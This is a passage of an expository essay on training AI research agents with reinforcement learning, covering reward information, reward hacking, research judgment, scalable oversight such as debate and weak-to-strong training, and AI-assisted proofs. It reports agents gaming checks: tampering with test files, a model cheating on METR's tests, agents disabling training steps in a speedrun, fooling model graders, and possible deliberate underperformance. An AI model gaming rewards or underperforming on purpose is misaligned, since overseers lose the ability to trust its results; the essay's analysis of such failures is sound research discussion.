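Going from ten-minute tasks to tasks that take a work week requires about eight doublings in length, so a staged programme might not need many stages. But it would need many checkable tasks at every length, and checkable tasks that take days are scarce. Chaining short problems together is an easy way to make long tasks, but each problem in the chain comes with clear instructions, whereas research also involves deciding what the next problem should be.

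### How little one reward tells the model

Ord compares the two stages of training by how much information they supply. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token at every position. This can supply up to 16 bits per token at the start and perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. A pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the reward carries

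−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 when *p* is 50% but only 0.08 when *p* is 1%. Spread over 10,000 tokens, one bit is 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of o3's ability took about a million output tokens, which would put reinforcement learning at around a millionth of pretraining's information per unit of computation.

This is a limit on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into it. Partial marks can carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant, while much of pretraining is spent learning things like the exact wording of a careless comment. Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Go agent couldn't have played noughts and crosses, and training DeepMind's Atari system on one game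 usually made it worse at learning another. He expects future gains to be concentrated in the subjects developers choose to train on.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation at the time of use. The low information per token can't explain this by itself, because a constant disadvantage would multiply the training needed for every level of performance by the same factor, without making further gains any harder. It could be part of the explanation if attempts get longer as the model improves, since each token would then carry less and less information.

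Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The second point weakens Ord's economic conclusion more than his technical one, because a developer could still face poor returns at the frontier even as the previous year's best capabilities became cheap.

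A million attempts at a 50% success rate would supply at most a million bits of information, or 125 kilobytes. That is very little for teaching a model a new field but could be plenty for choosing among habits it already has.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers tell these apart with *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero, so the average success rate on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

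Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but that the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. In a set of school mathematics problems, a base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems that it got right. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

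The opposing evidence includes ProRL (2025), a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL extended a model's abilities on puzzles that its base model did poorly on. For a cleaner test, they adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of problems, their 4-billion-parameter model never succeeded in 128 attempts.

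Training with ordinary pass/fail rewards failed because the model had no successes to reinforce. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that its programs passed. This helped only briefly, and the model still almost never wrote a program that passed every test. When they switched back to pass/fail rewards, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

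A model that fails 128 times may still be able to succeed. At 768 attempts per step, those 450 steps gave the model about 346,000 attempts, so a solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 35 times. Training can therefore amplify successes too rare for the usual test to detect. For practical purposes, a model that goes from no successes in 128 attempts to succeeding nearly always has gained a new ability. One could say that training only made an existing ability reliable, but by that standard the base model already has almost every ability.

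Agents might gain more from reinforcement learning, because base models have seen little text in which someone uses tools over many turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model solved 77 before reinforcement learning and 81 after. It solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before, a difference that could easily be chance. A version trained to imitate expert demonstrations on the same 200 training questions solved 73.

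A much larger comparison suggests the opposite. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and finished models on three agent benchmarks, and in 36 of the 42 cases the base model gained more from repeated attempts. On simulated online shopping, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the finished model. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from zero to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. The finished models ran without extended reasoning, and their post-training included more than reinforcement learning. Some of the loss may also be avoidable, since the trained agents lost less variety and did better on single attempts when Oh and colleagues varied the sampling temperature during training according to each task's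 difficulty.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how well the base model can already do the task. Training mostly makes success more reliable where the model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

On long tasks, making each step more reliable can give a model what is in practice a new ability, even if it could already do every step. A model that gets 90% of its steps right, and repairs none of its mistakes, completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost never succeed in a test with 128 attempts. If training raises the accuracy to 99.9%, the model completes the task about 90% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build complex reasoning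 that its base model lacked.

This suits the middle of the two-week study, when the agent must carry out many ordinary steps without a mistake. The loss of variety matters more on day 8, when the obvious hypotheses have failed. A base model that proposes the right explanation once in 100 attempts may be more useful then than a trained model that never does, provided someone can recognise the explanation.

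### Rewards for steps and rubrics

If a single final reward provides too little information, developers can add rewards for intermediate steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, calls step-level supervision and credit assignment the central technical problem in training them. Much of the work uses a *process reward model*, a separate model that scores each step.

One way to produce its training data is to restart the task from the same point many times, which *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) lists among several approaches. Suppose 12 of 20 continuations succeed when they start just before step 300, but only 4 of 20 succeed when they start just after it. The step cut the chance of success from about 60% to 20%, so it should receive a negative reward even if the original attempt succeeded. But evaluating all 1,000 steps of one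 attempt this way would take as much computation as 10,000 complete attempts. Methods that need less computation ask a language model to review a finished attempt and judge which steps helped.

When no program can judge the work, a model can grade it against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good work. *The Horizon Gap* describes SWE-TRACE, a system for training software agents that combines rubric-based rewards for steps with other rules. For the study of duplicate documents, a rubric might ask whether the agent stated in advance what would disprove its hypothesis, read a sample of the deleted documents, trained both sets of models on equal amounts of text and repeated the important runs. An agent that learned these habits would probably do better research, but a study could meet all four criteria and still test an uninteresting hypothesis. *PBSD* (2026) warns that when a rule captures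 only part of what makes an attempt useful, agents may learn to satisfy the rule itself.

### Whether the gains carry over

Rubrics would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved work that is hard to check. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did. It also cites findings that the reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with checkable problems, and that some gains come from superficial shortcuts. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the model could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems after learning to search, the same number as before.

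Sun and colleagues' 2025 results suggest where the limit might be. They trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate practice on rotating containers and rotating objects. The skills carried over fairly well to harder versions and to problems that combined the two, but mostly not to problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the ball repeat its path. Research needs both kinds of transfer, and finding a different kind of solution is closer to what a researcher does when the results contradict the hypothesis.

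### Reward hacking over long tasks

Training reinforces any attempt that passes the check, including one that passes by cheating. This is called *reward hacking*, and it is more likely to become the agent's main strategy on longer tasks. Honest success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, but changing a file of test results takes one command whether the task lasts ten minutes or a week. If an agent tampers with the check in 1% of its attempts, and nine out of ten of those pass, then 0.9% of all its attempts pass by cheating. If that rate stays the same on longer tasks, cheating makes up a larger share of the attempts that training reinforces.

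| Success rate of honest attempts | Share of rewarded attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

In the last case, the model mostly learns to tamper, and each round makes tampering more common in the next. Starting with short tasks and working up to longer ones helps here too, because the model then often succeeds without tampering.

Cheating is also harder to find in a long attempt. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 120 hours to read 2.4 million tokens, three times as long as the task was meant to take. Developers can have models read the records instead, but if those models' judgments affect the reward, the agent can learn to fool them too.

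Discovering a flaw in the check late also wastes more training time when tasks are long. In the table of equal budgets, a developer who found the flaw after 1,000 rounds would lose about a day of training on ten-minute tasks and nine months on one-week tasks. Tests might not reveal the flaw either, if the agent cheats on those too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's. Rewarding individual steps reduces the risk that honest work goes unrewarded, but in a task with a thousand graded steps it also gives the agent a thousand grades to exploit.

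## Research judgment and work that is hard to check

*Research judgment* is the ability to make the most important decisions in research well, such as which question deserves two weeks, when to give up on a failing line of work, and whether a result is sound enough to report. These decisions are hard to grade because nobody can fully write down what a good one looks like. In the study of duplicate documents, research judgment matters most on days 3, 7 and 8, while days 4 to 6 are mostly engineering.

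### Why judgment is slow to learn

A programmer knows within seconds whether a test passes. A researcher who chooses a question on day 3 learns on day 10 whether the study gave a clear answer, and perhaps years later whether the answer was useful. One person can finish only about 25 two-week studies a year. Luck also affects the results, so a good question can produce nothing useful and a poor one can lead to a valuable finding.

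If one way of choosing questions leads to a useful result 30% of the time and another 20%, a researcher would need about 150 studies using each, or twelve years of work, before the difference reached twice its standard error. People learn faster because they also learn from advisers, colleagues and other people's failures.

Experts can judge research before its final outcome is known, but their judgments are noisy too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a fresh committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

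### METR's judgment tasks

METR's original time-horizon tasks mostly do not test judgment. METR acknowledged in 2025 that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Witkin quotes this passage in *Against the METR graph* to criticise the benchmark. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that test judgment more directly.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a design could just pass METR's bar and still not be one that METR would run. The grades are more informative about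 progress than the employees' view, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning, a skill needed to review research. No program can determine what score a philosophical argument deserves, so the result presumably depends on whose judgment METR used as the standard.

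### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a larger share of a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so that the agents couldn't look up the findings, and set an agent to work on each. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect that new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for.

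Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold, with six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and internet access. The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers, and the experimenters had to fix only one fault, which was in the scaffold. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1.

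The agents' early hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with, but the agents tested them poorly. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got promising results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

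An agent can easily discard a good idea after a weak test. Suppose a new filter for duplicates really raises arithmetic scores by one percentage point, and the agent's first test has a standard error of one point. If the agent keeps the idea only when the measured gain is at least twice the standard error, it has a 16% chance of keeping it. With nine times as much data, the chance rises to 84%. Both agents could have done more work, since they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. METR's tasks would rarely expose this weakness because few of them require efficient use of a limited resource, as METR also acknowledged in the passage Witkin quotes.

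Dishonesty doesn't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, and both agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The scaffold probably isn't the main explanation either, because GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, repeated nearly all the same failures on one question.

Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. There was also no human comparison. The original authors took months, and a good researcher with only six days might have submitted a weak paper too. The experiment shows that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but it doesn't show that they were below human level on a six-day task. Still, a good researcher would probably not have stopped exploring after five hours with most of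 the budget left.

### The argument from verifiability

Making a model larger improves almost all of its skills, including those that are hard to check, but each increase costs more and takes longer to arrange than the last. Examples from skilled people can teach judgment, but only as fast as people can write them and up to about the level of the best people. Reinforcement learning is not limited to that level, but it needs a reliable way to check the model's work. If better algorithms contribute little, as the argument assumes, unbounded progress is possible only where success is easy to verify.

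On this view, automating AI research would not remove the limit. Agents could run the present process much faster, but if that process produces superhuman performance only on checkable tasks, they would just reach the same limit sooner. Proponents see mathematics as a test case. Models have produced proofs that a computer can check line by line, but these proofs mostly seem to combine known ideas in ways too laborious for people. An expert can follow them without learning a new concept.

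The argument that models can't be trained to improve at work that is hard to check is doubtful. If proving a theorem in reasonable time requires a new concept, then rewarding a correct proof also rewards finding that concept. Training might still take too long to find it, just as a program that wrote random proofs would eventually succeed, but only after an absurdly long time. The argument also assumes that training methods stay roughly the same. But developers can measure whether a new method learns from fewer examples, so finding better methods is itself partly checkable. If a model found a much better method, slow and rare feedback would be less of an obstacle.

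Ease of checking also doesn't explain every failure. OpenAI's agents have their lowest reported success rate on code for serving models, even though a program could test much of that code.

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* accepts that sparse, late results make ideas hard to train on, but argues that models without good ideas can still speed up research by shortening the time between a researcher's idea and its result. Suppose the researcher in the two-week study spends three days on judgment, and agents cut the other seven days of work to one. The researcher could then finish about 62 studies a year instead of 25, and get feedback on their judgment two and a half times as often. The laboratory could meanwhile record its researchers' actions and train models to imitate them.

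METR's assessment of Anthropic found much faster progress, with humans still in control. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Transfer, prediction and human ratings

The lack of a check would matter less if models also learned judgment from practice on checkable tasks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models had no external tools, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

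METR's improved grades for evaluation design suggest that judgment gets better, but larger models or human examples could have caused the improvement as easily as transfer. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's newest model as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what we would expect if transfer were weak. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher who worked on Google's PaLM 2 says they have not yet seen models produce simple, neat ideas, but thinks this may not matter much for automated research.

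Predicting the results of past experiments could give models faster feedback. A laboratory could hide the results of 10,000 past experiments, have a model forecast each one, and score the forecasts immediately. A model that forecast well could then help choose new experiments. Experiments supply the most information when their outcomes are hard to predict, but a coin toss is also hard to predict, so someone still has to judge which uncertainties matter. Past experiments are also ones that somebody thought worth running, so they give a model little practice with ideas that nobody has tried.

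People can rate the importance of research directly, but this takes a lot of time. If an expert needed two days to review each of the 10,000 attempts in the example of training on one-week tasks, the reviews would take 80 working years. Developers can instead train a model on a smaller set of ratings and use it to rate the rest. But Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's newest model is already very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

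A model trained on human ratings can surpass its raters, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. *Scalable oversight* is research on extending this ability so that people or weaker models can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or another model. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. One model might argue that removing duplicates harms arithmetic, and its opponent might point to 50 deleted documents that contained unique exercises. The judge could read those 50 instead of all the millions of documents.

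Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, they caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

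*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges chose the correct answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper calls this transfer, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer. Weaker models did not gain nearly as much in most settings, and some became less accurate. This is a problem for training, where models would have to do most of the judging.

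Other results are more favourable to model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate, consultancy and judging the answer alone as ways to produce rewards for a stronger model's answers. It also cites an earlier study of four oversight games, in which debate worked best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

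The two models can also try to settle their disagreement together, step by step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The comparison used a single pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation is also risky because two models that share a mistaken premise will agree on it, and the judge will have no disagreement to examine.

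Judges sometimes carry out checks wrongly. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim half the time, and a person performs one check in ten wrongly. A false claim then has at most a 60% chance of passing each check and a 0.6% chance of passing ten independent checks. But if each mistake makes a true claim fail, a true claim has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Requiring fewer passes would accept more true claims but also more false ones. For some decisions there may be nothing to check, because no document can show whether a question was worth asking.

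### Models that help people find faults

A model can also help a person by criticising work, including its own. Someone might need days to discover that a filter deleted arithmetic exercises, but only minutes to confirm it once a model has pointed to the relevant line of code. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people and models answered questions better together than either did alone, and other work in which the benefit depended heavily on the task.

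The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment received critiques throughout their work. One came from a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but mixed them with many minor complaints. The agents gave the objections and the minor complaints similar weight, and answered serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

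A person might have used the same reviews better, but would still have had to find the serious objections among the minor ones. If a review lists 40 faults, two of them fatal, and a reader has time to check only ten at random, the chance of checking at least one fatal fault is 44%.

The sub-agent never recommended accepting either paper. If it can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use it to train better research agents. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the sub-agent has this ability would require good papers as well as bad ones.

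### Learning from a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* concerns what happens when the supervision stays poor. Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment for studying it in 2023, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes in three steps:

1. Experimenters train a small model on correct answers, so that it can act as the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the experimenters train a large model on those labels.
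3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

(weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and a copy of the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap.

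A likely reason is that the large model already has most of the ability from pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no pattern, the large model can't learn to reproduce them on new examples. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theoretical account on which the gains appear when the strong model is unable to fit the weak model's mistakes. The same idea has a quantitative form, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as

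student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − *ε*)

The misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and *ε* is an error term. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.08 and *ε* is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13. Disagreeing with the teacher does not always help, since a student could disagree by being wrong more often. Earlier proofs often assumed that the student could represent the correct answers, but the 2025 paper removes that assumption.

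*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies another reason a student may fail to copy its teacher's mistakes. A student trained on few labelled examples cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, even if the two models have the same capacity. More labels could therefore lead the student to copy more of the teacher's mistakes.

Human reviewers' mistakes are most dangerous when they follow a simple pattern. If reviewers always accept an arithmetic test that really measures memory, a strong model can easily learn to accept it too. Burns and colleagues added a training term that makes the large model more confident in its own predictions. This helps when the model is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it would also reinforce the model's own mistakes. A model might also underperform on purpose. METR considered this possibility for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August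 2025* (2025) and judged it unlikely.

The experiments also differ from the case they are meant to represent. The large models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, while nobody has written examples of research beyond human ability. And the experimenters could calculate the gap only because they had the correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project by Wen and colleagues in which agents improved weak-to-strong training and outperformed a limited human baseline. A program scored the agents' attempts by how well the resulting models performed, but no such score exists for questions that people can't answer.

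## Results that match or exceed human researchers

When a program can score the work, experimenters can give people and agents the same problem and the same budget, then compare the results. Wen and colleagues' agents beat a human baseline this way, but the baseline was limited. METR has run two comparisons with better human data. In mathematics, models' results on open problems are now compared with those of everyone who has ever tried them, and the budgets are very unequal.

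### Equal budgets in machine learning

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning problems. Each expert or agent got a starting solution, a machine with up to six graphics processors, and a way to score their progress. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and 24% of these matched or beat METR's strong solutions. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours.

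The models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but a few good ones were enough for an early lead, because the models submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts and METR counted the best result from several runs. The models also showed expertise when each found its own way to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code, and both solutions beat those of all nine experts who tried the problem.

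The experts' lead at 32 hours also came from separate attempts, because METR took the best result from several experts who had each worked for eight hours. Only the rise in scores within those eight hours reflects people building on their own earlier steps, so RE-Bench is weak evidence about serial work that lasts longer than a day.

In July 2026, METR made a similar comparison based on spending. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed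 two of the most active contestants and had a model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let each run spend up to $10,000. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work should make it about 4% faster. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most only adjusted settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

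METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost of making training 1% faster, $2,500, is very uncertain, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's other figures. METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000, which at that price would pay for a hundred 1% gains. Compounded, those would make training 2.7 times as fast. The contestants made it 33 times as fast, so much of the earlier progress must have cost far less. If each 1% has become more expensive as the easy gains ran out, METR's price may be too low for the stage at which the agents started, and their true horizons would be longer.

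In both experiments, agents improved quickly on a small budget and then slowed down, while people kept improving. One reason may be that people learn from their failures. The contestants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and each of those may have helped them decide what to try next.

People may now take longer to catch up with the agents. In 2024 they overtook them between two and eight hours, whereas $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. But the two experiments used different problems and measured cost differently, so this isn't a reliable trend. METR also didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Its later pilot is the closest thing to a repeat with newer models, but all the participants, who were speeding up a training script, had help from Fable 5 or Opus 4.6.

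### A better bound from a failed attempt

The strongest candidates for results beyond any human come from mathematics. Anthropic announced one of them, about the Riemann zeta function, in August 2026. The places where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Over several decades, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

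Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic but is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's other messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Even if the sub-agents wrote all of them, each wrote only about half a million on average, which would take about an hour and a half at 100 tokens a second.

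The proof relies heavily on earlier papers, including one from 2000, and adds a fairly short step. Roughly, Claude found a setting in which zeros on the line contribute positive terms and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then used two totals to show that many terms must be positive. In the simplest argument of this kind, a list of numbers adds up to *S* and their squares add up to *Q*. If *S* is positive, at least *S*²/*Q* of the numbers must be positive. For example, when *S* is 90 and *Q* is 120, the list has at least 68 positive numbers, however many negative ones it has. The real proof is harder because the terms affect one another.

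Claude's main advantage seems to have been breadth. The ingredients were already published, and a specialist who had combined them might have found the remaining step. Claude's sub-agents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already done so. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then validated the proof and wrote a concise version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Anthropic said it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

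### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid spinning in a vortex that gets ever narrower and faster. OpenAI says that this establishes two of the official statements of the problem, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*

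International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof. They had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. That is 25 times as many as each of Claude's sub-agents could have written on average. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a Colombian press account, puts the reported cost at $15 million.

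People chose the problems and decided when to increase the number of agents. OpenAI began the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Such a rumour suggests that a problem is within reach, which makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it. OpenAI had also set its agents to work on several other Millennium Prize Problems, but this was the only one it announced as solved in September, so the result is a success selected from a larger number of attempts.

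NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* reported that the proof is 165 pages long and that GPT-6 Astra helped turn it into a form a computer can check. In late November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof seemed correct but had not fully vetted it. By then, Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger result about the same equations.

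In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts at once. Many came with computer-checkable proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in the release. Very few mathematicians publish that many papers in a lifetime, so the number is evidence of breadth.

### The Riemann hypothesis

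On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on the proof with an unreleased version of the model for about six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from Alpöge's four-page note, which explains who contributed what.

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on counting repeated roots, which mathematicians can detect with calculus, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge saw how two different ideas combined in a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding version of the real problem, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace repeated roots.

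Claude then suggested that the chain needed √*X* links for a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge said this suggestion was the one that would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

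Alpöge therefore chose a promising direction and held to it, a kind of decision that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment made badly. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Besides carrying out Alpöge's plan, Claude came up with at least one of the central ideas itself. Conrey told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof.

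On the same day, an incomplete proof by Alessandro Masullo became public. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and his approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. Several people have since used AI to find potential problems in the proof, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. If he can fix them, one person will have proved the same theorem without AI. Alpöge and Claude's work would then look much faster than human research, but not beyond what people could eventually achieve.

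### What a Lean proof certifies

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and released no paper. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

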